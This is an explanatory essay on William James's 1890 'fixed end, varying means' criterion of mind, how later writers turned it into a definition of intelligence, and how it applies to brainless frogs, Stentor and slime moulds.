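# William James's goal-directed definition of intelligence and its use for comparing minds across different substrates

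## What William James proposed in 1890

A goal-directed definition of intelligence counts a system as intelligent to the degree that it can reach the same end by different means when circumstances change. The definition doesn't require a brain, so biologists now apply it to single cells and regrowing tissues, and some researchers apply it to software too, hoping to compare minds that have almost nothing physical in common. Many of them credit the idea to the American psychologist and philosopher William James, who wrote something close to it near the start of a long book published in 1890.

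James (1842–1910) took a medical degree at Harvard in 1869, began teaching physiology there in 1872 and became an assistant professor of psychology in 1876. According to *The Hebb Synapse Before Hebb*, a history of early theories of learning and the brain, his book *The Principles of Psychology* took him twelve years, filled 1,200 pages in two volumes and remained a standard textbook for over thirty years. The passage about ends and means comes in chapter I, "The Scope of Psychology", where James had to decide what the other twenty-seven chapters should cover.

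### The card, the wall and the jar

James opens by defining psychology as the science of mental life, which includes feelings, desires, reasonings and decisions. He then asks whether psychology should also cover actions that look purposeful but are done without attention. People can walk, do up buttons, play the piano and even say their prayers while thinking about something else. Reflexes protect an animal automatically, yet they produce the same results that the animal pursues deliberately on other occasions.

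In *The Principles of Psychology*, James first said that the boundary of the mental is vague, and that a young science does better with a broad, vague subject than with a narrow, tidy one. He liked Herbert Spencer's formula that the essence of life, bodily and mental alike, is "the adjustment of inner to outer relations", though he called it "vagueness incarnate". He then used two pairs of examples to state more distinctly how mental life comes between an impression on the body and the body's reaction.

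William James compared iron filings drawn to a magnet with Romeo drawn to Juliet. The filings fly straight to the magnet and stick to it, but if a card covers its poles, they press against the card and never travel round the edge to touch the metal. Romeo also moves straight towards Juliet if nothing is in the way, but if there is a wall between them, he climbs over it or finds some other way round. The filings' path is fixed, and whether it leads to the magnet depends on accident. With the lover, James wrote, "it is the end which is fixed, the path may be modified indefinitely".

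The second pair, air bubbles and a frog, is more useful because everybody already grants that Romeo has a mind. Bubbles blown through a tube into the bottom of a pail of water rise to the surface. If a jar full of water is inverted over the pail, the bubbles lodge under the jar's upturned bottom, although a small deflection at the start or a short descent to the rim would have freed them. A frog in the same position also swims straight up at first, since it needs to breathe. When it meets the glass, it stops pushing upward and explores restlessly until it goes back down, finds the rim and comes up outside.

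Unlike the bubbles, the frog moves away from the surface in order to reach it. A straight approach reveals very little, since iron and air manage one too, so the difference shows when there is an obstacle in the way.

James observed that people no longer suppose that iron filings have loves, or that a purpose lying ahead of the filings draws them on. Physical causes push from behind, and the "end" that a stone or a bubble reaches is only the place where the pushing stops. If the conditions change, inorganic matter ends up somewhere else. With intelligent agents, by contrast, "altering the conditions changes the activity displayed, but not the end reached". James called the pursuit of future ends, together with a choice of means for attaining them, "the mark and criterion of the presence of mentality in a phenomenon".

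### Three parts, of which later writers keep two

The test requires a fixed end and a choice of means. James's explanation of why intelligent agents pass it adds a third element, the agent's idea of the end. The end stays constant, he wrote, because "the idea of the yet unrealized end" works together with the conditions to determine what the agent does. Romeo gets over the wall partly because he has Juliet in mind. Something in the agent represents a state of affairs that does not exist yet and affects what the agent does now.

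James reported an argument by the German author Liebmann that depends on this third part. A fast clock obeys the laws of mechanics exactly as well as the best chronometer does, but nobody supposes that it notices its error and tries to correct it. A person who says "Twice four are two" is also obeying mechanical laws, if the brain is a mechanism, but can notice the mistake and condemn it by reference to what the answer should have been. James cited this argument alongside some experiments on frogs without brains. He declined to say whether any of the writers involved had argued well, and cited them only to show that they all relied on the same test.

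Most present-day users of James's definition keep the fixed end and the varying means but drop the condition that the system has an idea of the end. Pezzulo and Levin (2026), in *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence*, state that a system can have goals without knowing what they are, as long as it navigates towards a preferred state. *Collective intelligence* (2024), a review of group problem-solving in biology, likewise uses intelligence "in William James' sense" and states that this does not require attributing human-level reflection to the systems it covers.

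These disclaimers do not quite address James's point, because he did not require a system to know what its goals are, which is a fairly advanced ability. Romeo has to think of Juliet, but not about his own thinking. A system without self-knowledge may or may not contain some inner representation of its goal. Chis-Ciure and Levin (2025) argue in *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0* that flatworms do contain one, in the form of an electrical pattern in their tissue that encodes how many heads the worm should grow after an injury, regardless of how many it has now. If they are right, the third part returns as a finding about particular tissues and no longer as part of the definition.

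The definition can reasonably leave out the idea of the end because nobody can see it. Anyone can check whether the frog in the jar reaches the air and whether it changes its route, but James inferred the frog's idea of the air from that route. The reduced version, now called James's criterion, is the part of his proposal that an observer can apply: a system shows mind when it reaches the same end by different means as conditions change. An "end" or "goal" here is the state that the system keeps reaching or restoring, and the term does not imply that the system is aware of it.

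### What James did not claim

James treated purposeful action as a *mark* of mind, in the way that a rash is good evidence of measles but is not the disease. He did not define intelligence in the sense of saying what it consists in. The table of contents of *The Principles of Psychology* likewise lists "pursuit of ends and choice" as the "marks of Mind's presence". In the preface, James included thoughts and feelings among the data that psychology has to assume before it can begin. He adopted the test of purposeful action only to mark off the book's subject matter "so far as action enters into it", and the book also covered feelings that lead to no visible action.

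James's criterion sorts performances into intelligent and mechanical ones, but it has no scale on which a frog could score higher than a fish. By contrast, Legg and Hutter (2007) wrote in *Universal Intelligence* that intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of ...". This definition is a matter of degree and counts success across many goals and settings. James came nearest to a ranking some fifteen pages later, in chapter II, when he remarked that people have always considered those guided by the most distant ends to be the most intelligent. The distance of ends is a different quantity from the variety of means. Pezzulo and Levin use the "cognitive light cone" to represent something similar to the distance of ends, namely how large a goal a system can pursue in space and time. The light cone is closer in spirit to James's remark about distant ends than to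 his example of Romeo.

The omission that matters most for biology concerns growth. James named the growth and movements of plants, and development, digestion and secretion in animals, as processes with useful results that may all be the work of "automatic mechanism", as most people of his day supposed. A useful outcome was not enough for him, because blind mechanical causes could produce it. Biologists now apply his criterion most eagerly to development, an extension that James did not make himself. It may be justified, since he wrote only that these processes "may" be automatic and reported what most people supposed, and since later experiments have put obstacles in the way of developing tissue, as his test requires.

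Levin (2023), in *Bioelectric networks*, describes James's definition as "intentionally agnostic about the composition of the agent". The definition doesn't mention materials, but there is less evidence that James intended it to be agnostic about them. A few pages before his example of the iron filings, he postulated that the brain is the one immediate bodily condition of mental operations, and he described the rest of the book as more or less a proof of that postulate.

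### How a criterion became a quotation

The sentence now attributed to James, "Intelligence is a fixed goal with variable means of achieving it," does not appear in chapter I. The closest phrase there is his exclamation about the frog, "Again the fixed end, the varying means!" The sentence may still be his, since it could come from one of the book's twenty-seven other chapters or from his other writing. But anyone who cites the Romeo passage for it is citing a paraphrase.

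Writers have treated the passage as a definition since at least the 1990s. The psychologist Steven Pinker, introducing the ideas of *How the Mind Works* (1997), dismissed the old joke that intelligence is whatever IQ tests measure, said that "a better definition" came from James, and quoted the lines on Romeo and the filings. Books on control theory, the study of systems that hold some quantity steady by acting against disturbances, have also used the passage to discuss purpose. *Without Miracles*, a book on the Living Control Systems website, quotes the frog example and criticizes Pavlov, Watson, Thorndike and Skinner for later discounting purpose altogether in their accounts of behaviour. *The Study of Living Control Systems*, from Cambridge University Press, also quotes James and retells the parable as a correct account of purposeful behaviour, in which a person or animal achieves goals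 by varying its actions as necessary.

The sentence was in print by June 2022, when Fields and Levin (2022) used it as the epigraph to *Competency in Navigating Arbitrary Spaces as an Invariant for Analyzing Cognition* and attributed it to James. It may well be older. Michael Levin, a biologist at Tufts University, is the most prolific present-day user of the criterion, and the wording varies across his papers. *Bioelectric networks* has a different version in quotation marks, "the ability to reach the same goal by different means". *Darwin's agential materials* (2023), which Levin published eleven days earlier, uses those words without quotation marks and presents them as how James "defined" intelligence. *Intelligence Without a Brain*, an article from the John Templeton Foundation, then turned the phrase into a complete sentence and attributed it to James.

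Other papers are more careful about attribution. Chis-Ciure and Levin write of intelligence "in the sense of William James" and explain that sense in their own words. Pezzulo and Levin reuse the 2022 sentence but call it a definition "attributed to" James, which is about right.

The versions also differ slightly in content. Taken literally, "a fixed goal with variable means" would cover a creature that tries different things and always fails, whereas "the ability to reach the same goal" requires that it sometimes succeed. Levin and *Collective intelligence* both refer to a *degree* of ability, which turns James's yes-or-no criterion into a quantity. Chis-Ciure and Levin add that the diverse means have to appear "when circumstances change", a condition that James insisted on and both popular wordings omit. This condition separates a commuter who changes routes because the bus has stopped running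 from one who alternates between two bus routes for variety, though both reach the same goal by different means.

The paraphrase is a fair summary of the first two parts of James's proposal. He said that everyone uses this test to tell an intelligent performance from a mechanical one, so the link with intelligence is his. Later writers turned the test into a definition and, in most versions, added the idea of degrees.

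### Putting the test to an unfamiliar system

People who extend James's criterion beyond frogs use the terms *substrate* and *goal-directed*. A system's substrate is what it consists of, such as neurons, other living cells, electrical parts or software. Its behaviour is goal-directed when the end it tends to reach explains or predicts that behaviour better than anything else does. For example, an observer who knows that a frog is trying to reach the air can predict what it will do under a jar, under a plank or in a tank with a hole in the side, which a list of leg movements would not make possible.

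A *behavioural definition* applies a term to a system based on what it does, regardless of how it works inside or what, if anything, it feels like to be that system. *Plant intelligence dux* (2024), a defence of the idea that plants are intelligent, quotes an example from the psychologist Anastasi, for whom intelligence is "not an entity within the organism but a quality of behaviour". Such a definition is attractive because it can cover a slime mould and a computer program in the same terms. The drawback is that two systems that behave alike are classified the same way, even if one has an idea of its goal and the other has only a lucky arrangement of parts.

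The usefulness of James's definition depends heavily on how carefully someone applies it. Applying it carefully mostly means asking five questions, and James's examples show why each one is needed.

1. *Which end stays fixed, and who identified it?* James decided that the filings' end was contact with the magnet, and by that standard they fail. Had he called it "getting as close as the obstacle allows", they would succeed every time. Fields and Levin accept that observers define the problem a system is solving, and they treat each such definition as a hypothesis, to keep or drop according to how much prediction and control it provides.

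2. *What blocked the usual path?* Without a wall Romeo and the filings behave alike, so a system that nobody has obstructed has not yet taken the test.

3. *What new means appeared?* The frog swam downwards. A bubble that slips out because someone has tilted the jar has reached the air too, but it has done nothing new.

4. *Had evolution, training or design prepared the response?* Frogs breathe air and live in ponds, and their ancestors presumably met plenty of floating obstacles. Swimming down and trying elsewhere may be an inherited second routine, ready for use when the first one fails. James's wording does not distinguish a routine of that kind from a solution that the animal works out on the spot.

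5. *What simpler account would fit?* A frog that thrashed about at random when short of breath would also find the rim sooner or later, and "restlessly explore" is a phrase that suits random thrashing rather well. Comparative psychologists have a rule for such cases, Morgan's Canon, which tells them not to credit an animal with a higher faculty when a lower one would explain the act. Fields and Levin reject the rule as a built-in bias towards underestimating what systems can do. James's own standard was closer to Morgan's: he asked whether the character of the actions is such that "we must believe" the animal performs them for the sake of their result.

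## The frog without a brain

The frog in James's jar had a whole brain, but in the same chapter he described frogs that lacked part or all of theirs. These frogs also found new ways to the same result when an experimenter blocked the usual one. If varying the means to a fixed end is the mark of mind, a headless frog seems to have a mind. By 1890 physiologists had been arguing about such animals for almost forty years.

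### Pflüger's acid and Goltz's glass bell

The dispute began with an 1853 book by the German physiologist Eduard Pflüger. *The Curious Case of the Decapitated Frog* (Klein, 2016), a history of the dispute, describes Pflüger's best-known experiment as later textbooks taught it. The experimenter destroys the frog's brain, hangs the animal from a hook and touches its thigh with filter paper dipped in acetic acid. The frog wipes the acid away with one foot. The experimenter rinses the frog, waits five minutes, cuts off that foot and applies the acid again. The frog then typically wipes with a different foot or rubs its thigh against any nearby surface.

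In James's version, a headless frog with acid on its right knee wipes it off with its right foot and, after that foot is amputated, "often" with its left. He was right to write "often", because sometimes the frog only waves the stump in the air. James added in chapter II that many frogs make some useless movements with the stump, pause "as if for deliberation", and then rapidly move the opposite foot to the spot. He didn't say how many frogs switched feet and how many did not.

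In 1869 Friedrich Goltz, another German physiologist, published more spectacular results from frogs that had lost their cerebral hemispheres, the uppermost part of the brain. When such a frog swam up into an inverted glass bell, it often went back down and came out under the rim, much as an intact frog does. Goltz also sewed up one leg of a "brainless" frog and laid it on its back. It still turned over, although this required very different movements from the usual ones. In a third experiment, which Klein recounts, Goltz irritated the hind legs of a frog without hemispheres, and it hopped towards a distant window, going round a barrier in the way. When he moved the barrier to block that route, the frog took another.

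These frogs had lost different amounts of brain, which matters for what they can prove. Klein calls the frog under the bell decapitated, whereas James wrote that it had lost only its hemispheres. James's version is easier to believe, given what he reported about frogs after each cut:

| What the experimenter leaves in place | What the frog still does | What it usually no longer does |
|---|---|---|
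| Spinal cord only | Wipes acid off its breast, elbow or knee; often switches feet | Breathe, sit up, move about, turn over from its back |
| Cord, medulla oblongata (the lowest part of the brain) and cerebellum | Also breathes, crawls, swims feebly and turns over | Climb a board as it tilts |
| Everything except the hemispheres | Also swims normally and avoids obstacles it sees | Move without a prompt, feed itself, show fear |

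A frog with only a spinal cord could hardly have swum out from under a bell, and the frog with the sewn leg must have kept at least its medulla. Switching feet to wipe is the only one of these feats that a frog can perform with just its spinal cord, so the case for a mind in the spinal cord depends on it. William Rutherford reported in 1871 that the switch still occurred after he had severed the cord below the medulla.

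### Would a trigger switch legs?

Pflüger concluded that the spinal cord is an organ of consciousness in its own right. His chief ally in Britain was George Henry Lewes, a literary critic and philosopher who also did physiology. James summarized their reasoning by comparing the frog's legs to the barrels of a double-barrelled shotgun. If irritated skin sets off the right leg as a trigger fires its own barrel, cutting off the right foot would spoil the wipe, but nothing would make the left leg move. Pulling the right trigger does not fire the left barrel just because the right one is empty. But if the right leg moved *in order to* remove the acid, the animal would naturally try something else when the easiest means failed.

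Lewes had a more general argument, which Klein calls the mechanist's dilemma. Lewes was confident that he could produce in a headless frog any outward sign of sensation and will that anyone proposed. His opponents would then have to either grant that headless frogs feel and will or admit that they had no evidence that whole frogs do.

One of Lewes's demonstrations used a frog with an intact brain and a spinal cord cut about halfway down the back. When he irritated the front of the body, the frog crawled with its forelegs and dragged its hind legs. When he irritated the rear, the hind legs tried to crawl while the forelegs lay still. Most observers would say that the hind legs had lost voluntary control, since they did nothing while the front half crawled. By the same reasoning, the forelegs had lost it too, even though they were still connected to the brain. Lewes preferred to say that each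 segment has its own centre of will.

### The mechanist reply

The philosopher Rudolf Lotze objected early on that the frog's nervous system might have acquired these responses by training before the operation. They would then look purposive only because they were complex. His opponents had a good counterexample, a movement the frog was unlikely to have practised. If an experimenter lays the frog on its back, holds one leg straight up and puts acid on it, the frog raises the other leg into the same position and wipes.

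But the mechanist can explain the frog's switch to its other leg without Lotze's claim about training. The shotgun argument works only against a machine with one response per trigger, and a machine can have two. When the stump misses, the acid stays on the skin, so a circuit that brought in the second leg whenever irritation continued would produce the switch without any representation of clean skin.

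Lewes himself recorded a sequence of responses that fits this account rather well. His frog had nothing above the medulla. A light touch on the eye makes the frog close its eyelid. After three or four touches it raises a foreleg to push the irritant away, and after more it turns its head aside. However long the experimenter goes on, the frog never hops or crawls away. It seems to go through a short list of responses in order until none are left.

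The English biologist T. H. Huxley replied more boldly in 1874, granting that the headless frog's movements were purposive but denying that purposive movement is evidence of consciousness, in frogs or in people. He wrote that consciousness accompanies the body's workings without influencing them, as a steam-whistle accompanies a locomotive's machinery. He also held that only the brain produces consciousness, because people with serious injuries to the front of the brain lose it, and frogs are presumably built on the same plan. Lewes answered that destroying one part can stop a process that also depends on other parts. Breathing, for example, stops when the medulla is destroyed, but it also requires lungs and blood. Huxley had already admitted that logic could not refute someone who believed that a severed spinal cord had its own consciousness but no way to report it.

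Klein argues that no experiment could have settled the dispute, since each side had to choose beforehand what would count as an outward sign of consciousness. He says physiologists sided with Huxley because research into reflexes flourished. By 1911 the Harvard physiologist Walter Cannon was telling students that purposive movements are not necessarily intended. Klein seems right about consciousness, but experiments can help to show whether the frog's spinal cord contains prepared responses.

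### How James handled the dispute

James declined to judge these arguments in chapter I, and he opened chapter II with an awkward consequence of his own test. Closing an eye when a cinder enters it, throwing out an arm in a fall and running for a train all suit their ends. James noted that an outside observer who takes the choice of proper means as the criterion of mind would have to call all three intelligent, and might be "wholly at a loss" to tell automatic acts from voluntary ones.

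James then contrasted how predictable the frogs are. A frog with only a spinal cord wipes almost as regularly as a jumping-jack twitches when someone pulls the string. A physiologist can draw responses from a frog without hemispheres much as an organist draws notes by pulling stops. A whole frog is "incalculable" and may flee, or swell up and sit still. James's first explanation was that the lower centres respond only to what is present, while the hemispheres store memories that let the animal respond to what is absent. He wrote that no animal without hemispheres can "deliberate, pause, postpone", which seems inconsistent with the pause he had described six pages earlier.

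James had warned that this scheme was too simple, and he qualified it towards the end of the chapter. Schrader, who operated with great care and kept his frogs alive for a long time, found that without hemispheres they moved spontaneously, ate flies and buried themselves in the ground. James concluded that all nerve centres probably are, or once were, organs of consciousness, and that even the spinal cord may have "some little power of will". Goltz thought that the frog's cord had no power to adapt, but James suggested in a footnote that beheaded frogs may die too soon to learn. He cited work by Rosenthal and Mendelssohn in which reflexes took new paths through the cord after the old ones were cut.

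Chapter V deals with Huxley's theory directly. James had already noticed in *Are We Automata?* (1879) that Huxley and Lewes were making the same argument in opposite directions. Huxley reasoned from a frog's spinal cord, which acts sensibly without consciousness, to the human brain, while Lewes reasoned from the human brain, whose acts feeling appears to guide, to the cord. In the book, James repeated that such arguments "can eat each other up to all eternity" and looked for other evidence.

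James argued that consciousness affects behavior by selecting among possible actions. A simple nervous system does a few things reliably, while a complex one can respond to very slight differences in its surroundings but is unstable for that reason. He compared its performances to throws of dice, which consciousness loads by reinforcing the tendencies that serve the animal's interests and checking the rest. As evidence, he noted that consciousness is most intense when people hesitate and fades when they act from habit. He also pointed out that injured brains gradually recover their old functions, while a machine that has lost a valve just runs differently. He called this evidence circumstantial, and the comparison with machines is weaker now that engineers have built devices that correct their own errors.

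James's account of ends is a problem for people who now apply his criterion to unconscious systems. He argued that, in purely physical terms, an animal's survival is only an outcome that an onlooker picks out, and that "real ends" appear in the world when a consciousness wants them. By that standard, the clean skin that a headless frog keeps restoring is a real end only if the frog's spinal cord is to some degree conscious, which James thought possible. Otherwise, it is a goal only in the observer's description. People who use the reduced criterion can accept this, since they define an end by what the system restores, but they cannot claim that James agreed with them.

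### What later physiologists found in the cord

The frog that wiped a leg held straight up was the best evidence against a fixed set of movements. Ninety years after *The Principles of Psychology*, Fukson, Berkinblit and Feldman studied a similar ability in *The spinal frog takes into account the scheme of its body* (1980). They stimulated the far end of a foreleg, electrically or with a chemical, in frogs whose spinal cords were disconnected from the brain. The hind leg first moved to an intermediate posture, which was the same wherever the foreleg was. It then moved to a final posture in which every joint except the hip was fully extended, and the hip's angle varied with the position of the target. So the cord doesn't need to store a separate movement for every position of the body, because it can use one movement and adjust the angle of the hip.

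Sergio and Ostry (1993), in *Three-dimensional kinematic analysis of frog hindlimb movement in reflex wiping*, measured how far the adjustment goes. They cut the spinal cords of seven bullfrogs and placed scraps of acid-soaked blotting paper, about two square millimetres each, at eight positions on the back. They recorded roughly ten trials per position for each frog, with extensive data from four of them. The farther forward the paper was, the farther forward the frog put its foot. The frog did not adjust for how close the paper was to the side or the midline, but it still got the paper off because a different part of the foot happened to meet it.

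An observer who saw only the successes would conclude that the frog aims in two directions, when it aims in only one. Earlier researchers had also named one phase of the wipe "aiming", but Sergio and Ostry found that the tip of the foot on average moved away from the paper during that phase, and they renamed it "pre-whisk".

The cord also uses force fields to correct a wipe when something strikes the leg partway through. A force field is the pattern of pushes that a group of muscles produces at the end of the limb, depending on where the limb is. Stimulating a single region of the frog's cord produces such a field, and its forces converge on a particular point, according to the review *Muscle synergies in neuroscience and robotics*. In *Rapid Correction of Aimed Movements by Summation of Force-Field Primitives*, Kargo and Giszter found that the frog gets past the obstruction by adding one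 more field to the sequence already under way. The added field's strength depends on how hard the impact was and when it came, but its duration is constant.

*Spinal primitives and intra-spinal micro-stimulation (ISMS) based prostheses*, another review, reports that the effects of stimulating the cord failed to add up in 15–20% of trials, and that in all of those trials only one pattern appeared. A circuit of this kind can therefore "choose" between two movements in the sense that it produces one and suppresses the other. The pause "as if for deliberation" that James described could be a similar competition between movements, but the later experimenters moved the target, disturbed the leg or stimulated the cord rather than cutting off a foot.

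### The five questions, and what to do about the answers

For a frog with only a spinal cord, the answers are fairly clear.

1. The fixed end is skin free of the irritant. The experimenter identified it, by putting the acid there.
2. Amputation blocked the usual path. In the later studies the target moved or something struck the leg.
3. The new means were the opposite foot, a nearby surface, a changed hip angle or an added push.
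4. The response was very probably prepared. Sergio and Ostry list wiping with the *other* hind leg as a normal reaction to an irritant on a hind leg, so the switch calls up a movement that the cord already has.
5. A simpler account is that continuing irritation sets off the next wipe available. This remains an inference for the foot switch itself.

The frog's cord meets James's criterion, but few people would call it a mind. One could add a limit to the criterion, but excluding all prepared responses would be too strict, since that might also exclude the intact frog under the jar. James's distinction between present and absent objects is more promising, because an experimenter can check whether a system keeps pursuing something that has stopped stimulating it. The wiping frog shows no sign of doing this.

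The other response is to treat the criterion as a scale, on which the spinal cord scores low and the whole frog higher. James's series of cuts already provides a rough scale within one species, since each additional part of the brain left in place lets the frog overcome more kinds of obstacle. The scale would have to count kinds of obstacle rather than movements, because a frog with only its spinal cord can move a foot to many places on its back but still can't turn itself over.

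## Single cells that change their tactics

Lewes's frog went through a short series of responses when he kept touching its eye. Some single-celled pond organisms do much the same without any nervous system. If a single cell can meet James's criterion, the criterion doesn't require a brain or even a spinal cord. Biologists have disagreed since about 1900 over how much to infer from such behavior.

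### Stentor under irritation

*Stentor roeseli* is a trumpet-shaped single cell, just large enough to see with the naked eye. It attaches its narrow end to algal debris with a holdfast of mucus and beats the cilia (tiny hairs) around its wide end to draw in food. In *Behavior of the Lower Organisms* (1906), the American zoologist Herbert Spencer Jennings described what it did when he repeatedly released carmine, a red powder, near its mouth. The cell first bent away. As the powder kept coming, it reversed its cilia to drive the water off, then contracted onto its holdfast, and finally pulled itself loose and swam away. The later responses were more disruptive, since a contracted cell can't feed and a detached one has to find a new place to live.

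Jennings's account lost credibility in 1967, when Reynierse and Walsh failed to reproduce it. They could not obtain *S. roeseli*, so they used *Stentor coeruleus*, a relative that much prefers to swim. They also changed the experiment to test conditioning, prodding the cells with a dissecting needle to signal that carmine was coming. The cells quickly swam off under every condition. Reynierse wrote that Jennings's account "makes good reading" but had not proved reproducible, and specialists largely agreed for fifty years.

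Dexter, Prabakaran and Gunawardena (2019), in *A Complex Hierarchy of Avoidance Behaviors in a Single-Cell Eukaryote*, returned to the species Jennings had studied. Carmine rarely had any effect on these cells, possibly because the dye's composition has changed since Jennings's day. A suspension of tiny plastic beads with a little sodium azide, a poison, reliably provoked a response. Over eighteen days of experiments, they filmed about 70 cells and saw every response Jennings had described, though few cells went through the whole series.

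To test whether the responses come in a particular order, the researchers compared their counts with the even split expected if a coin toss decided each case. The Z score is the number of standard deviations between the counts and that split.

| What Dexter and colleagues counted | Result | Z score |
|---|---|---|
| Cells that contracted at some point before detaching | 44 of 44 | 6.6 |
| Cells that bent or altered their cilia at some point before detaching | 30 of 44 | 2.4 |
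| Cells showing both a mild response and a contraction, with the mild one first | 40 of 44 | 5.4 |

The first result is weaker evidence than its score suggests. Detaching ends the record, so any cell that contracts often and rarely detaches will have contracted before it detached. The last result is the best evidence for an order, because contractions outnumber the milder responses in the records and frequency alone would tend to put a contraction first.

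Dexter and colleagues also found that the last step, detachment, looks random. If a cell has the same chance *p* of detaching after every contraction, the share still attached after *k* contractions is (1 − *p*)^*k*. The observed share fell exponentially at a rate of 0.689 per contraction, which gives *p* = 1 − e^(−0.689), or about 0.50. A cell that had contracted five times was apparently no more likely to detach after the next contraction than one that had contracted once. This counts against the natural reading of Jennings, in which the cell gives up on contracting after repeated failure.

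But the estimate covers only the 44 cells that detached, and leaves out one that contracted twenty times after a single pulse without detaching. Pooling different cells could also hide a rising tendency to detach within each cell, because the cells that detach soonest drop out of the count early.

The experiment had other limits. The experimenters watched the cell to decide when to send each pulse, and they set aside no fixed period for observing undisturbed cells. In 10 of the 70 stretches of film before the first pulse, the cell already showed one of the four responses, nearly always a mild one. But those cells were not going through the series, and on one occasion two cells responded differently to the same pulse. Jennings was right that *S. roeseli* changes its response while the irritation stays much the same.

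### A slime mould in a trap

The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* spends part of its life as a plasmodium, a single spreading cell with many nuclei. Different parts of it pulse at different rates. Food speeds up the pulsing nearby, and the cell's contents flow toward it. A creature that only followed food would get stuck behind an obstacle on the direct route, as James's bubbles do.

Reid, Latty and colleagues (2012), in *Slime mold uses an externalized spatial “memory” to navigate in complex environments*, built such an obstacle by laying a U-shaped piece of plastic on agar jelly, with its open side towards the slime mould and a well of sugar solution behind its base. The sugar spread through the agar under the plastic, but the slime mould wouldn't cross the dry plastic. The scent therefore led it into the U, and it could reach the well only by first moving away from it, as the frog has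 to swim down to reach the air.

The plasmodium leaves a mat of transparent slime wherever it has been. Reid and colleagues first tested plasmodia in a Y-shaped maze with identical food at the end of each arm and slime in only one arm. Of 40 plasmodia, 39 took the clean arm. When both arms had slime, the plasmodia showed no preference but still went ahead, so slime discourages them without stopping them.

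In the trap, 23 of 24 plasmodia (96%) reached the sugar within 120 hours on clean agar, but only 8 of 24 (33%) did when the experimenters had coated the whole surface with slime beforehand. A plasmodium's own trail no longer stood out on the coated agar, so it had no record of where it had been. It moved at about the same speed but spent almost ten times as long going over ground it had already covered. With no trap in the dish, 12 of 13 plasmodia reached the sugar on clean agar and 15 of 16 on slime, so the coating had not hidden the sugar.

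This record lies outside the cell, so the cell needs no map or memory of the trap. Reid and colleagues took the problem from robotics, where engineers had found that a robot heading straight for a goal gets stuck in such traps unless it can avoid its past positions. The trail records only where the cell has been and does not represent the sugar, which the cell senses throughout the experiment.

Both cells change their means, and the five questions have fairly short answers:

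| | *Stentor* | *Physarum* |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed end, and who identified it | Freedom from the irritant; the experimenters | Contact with the sugar; the experimenters |
| What blocked the usual path | More irritant arrived after the mild responses | A dry barrier lay across the direct route |
| New means | A contraction, then departure | A retreat from the sugar and a way round the barrier |
| Had evolution, training or design prepared it? | Very probably evolution; untrained cells have all four responses | Very probably evolution; untrained cells avoid slime |
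| Simpler account | Irritation makes stronger responses likelier, and chance settles the last step | The cell follows sugar and avoids slime |

### Loeb, Jennings and the forced movement

The physiologist Jacques Loeb already had a simple account of this sort in Jennings's time. He explained the behaviour of simple organisms by *tropisms*, a term from the study of plants. In his account, light, gravity or a chemical acts unequally on the two sides of a body and turns it until the effect is equal, and the organism then moves towards the source or away from it. Loeb called these forced movements, and they do not involve trying one thing after another.

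Jennings thought that a disturbed organism often varies its movements until one relieves the disturbance. Gershman, Balbi and colleagues (2021) write in *Reconsidering the evidence for learning in single cells* that Jennings, unlike Loeb, looked for mechanisms linking sensation to movement, and believed that the mechanisms in animals were elaborated forms of similar ones in simpler organisms. Jennings took care to rule out fatigue as the reason *Stentor* changed its response, and called the change "regulatory, not merely haphazard".

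Loeb could easily have explained the slime mould's behaviour. An automatic attraction to sugar takes it into the trap, and an automatic aversion to slime gets it out. *Stentor* is harder for him to explain, because much the same stimulus makes it bend at one moment and contract at another. Either something inside the cell must have changed or chance must play a large part, and a fixed list of stimuli and responses allows for neither. Even if the cell did change internally, that would be far from enough to show that it has a purpose.

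Jennings also suspected that size affects people's judgement. *Cellular Autonomy in Evolution* (Money, 2026) quotes him as writing that if *Amoeba* were as large as the animals people meet every day, they would attribute pleasure, pain and hunger to it on exactly the same grounds as they do to a dog. He may well be right about people, but that doesn't settle whether those grounds are good enough for either *Amoeba* or dogs.

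### Purpose without the inner idea

Some philosophers and psychologists at Harvard avoided the question by defining purpose so that an observer could find it in behaviour. In *The Freudian Wish* (1915), Edwin Holt imagined a small swimming animal with two light-sensitive spots wired to two fins, so that it turned towards the light. This response was very like one of Loeb's tropisms. Holt thought such behaviour already had an object, because it depended on something in the animal's surroundings. He saw a wish as a more complicated case of the same relation.

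Ralph Barton Perry added learning in "Docility and Purposiveness" (1918), where "docility" meant the capacity to be taught. He looked for purpose in an animal that keeps trying different acts until one satisfies a standing tendency, and then retains the act that worked. Edward Tolman made this the basis of *Purposive Behavior in Animals and Men* (1932). In Tolman's sense, a rat in a maze has the purpose of getting food if it persists through trial and error and comes to pick the quicker routes, regardless of what it has in mind.

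Perry and Holt both studied under James, and Perry later wrote his biography. Tolman reached Harvard in 1911, the year after James died, studied with Perry and Holt, and credited Perry with the basic idea. These personal connections are easier to show than that any of the three took the definition from James's passage on Romeo and the iron filings. Perry and Holt drew more clearly on a later essay, "Does 'Consciousness' Exist?" (1904), in which James argued that consciousness is a function and not a thing. If that essay was the main influence, James himself helped to remove from the definition the inner idea of the end that he had included in 1890.

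Tolman's definition is easier to apply than James's full proposal but stricter than the reduced criterion. *Stentor* meets James's criterion by going through responses it already has, but to meet Tolman's it would have to get better at reaching its goal.

### Can a single cell learn?

Switching and learning can look alike in a single session. A cell that switches tactics uses an evolved response and may do exactly the same the next day, whereas a cell that learns responds differently later because of what happened to it. In habituation, the simplest kind of learning, an organism stops responding to a harmless, repeated stimulus. In associative learning, it comes to treat one event as a sign of another, as Pavlov's dogs did.

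Few researchers doubt that single cells habituate. *S. coeruleus* contracts when something jolts its dish and gradually stops if the jolts continue. Neuroscience News' *How a Brainless Organism Learns Using Neuron-Like Machinery* reports that habituation involves calcium signals and CaMKII, an enzyme that also works in neurons. But according to *Molecular pathways for learning in the single-cell Stentor coeruleus* (2026), two drugs that impair protein production made the cells habituate faster, contrary to their effects in animals. Habituation also removes an old response without giving the cell a new way to reach a goal.

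Associative learning would be better evidence, but apparent cases of it have often had another explanation. In 1940 French found that *Paramecium*, another single-celled swimmer, got faster at escaping from a narrow tube by swimming downwards, resembling Tolman's rat. In 1994 Hinkle and Wood tested *Stentor* in tubes and found that the cells swam downwards more and more with practice even when the way out was at the top, with no sign that escape caused the change. French's result alone could not show whether the cells had learned to escape or had only come to swim downwards more, because the way out was at the bottom.

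The longest argument concerns Beatrice Gelber, who began training *Paramecium* as a graduate student at Indiana University. In an experiment published in 1952, she repeatedly dipped a wire into a culture for fifteen seconds, coating it on every third dip with bacteria, which *Paramecium* eats. Afterwards, more cells clung to the wire even when it was clean. Cells exposed only to the bare wire showed no such change.

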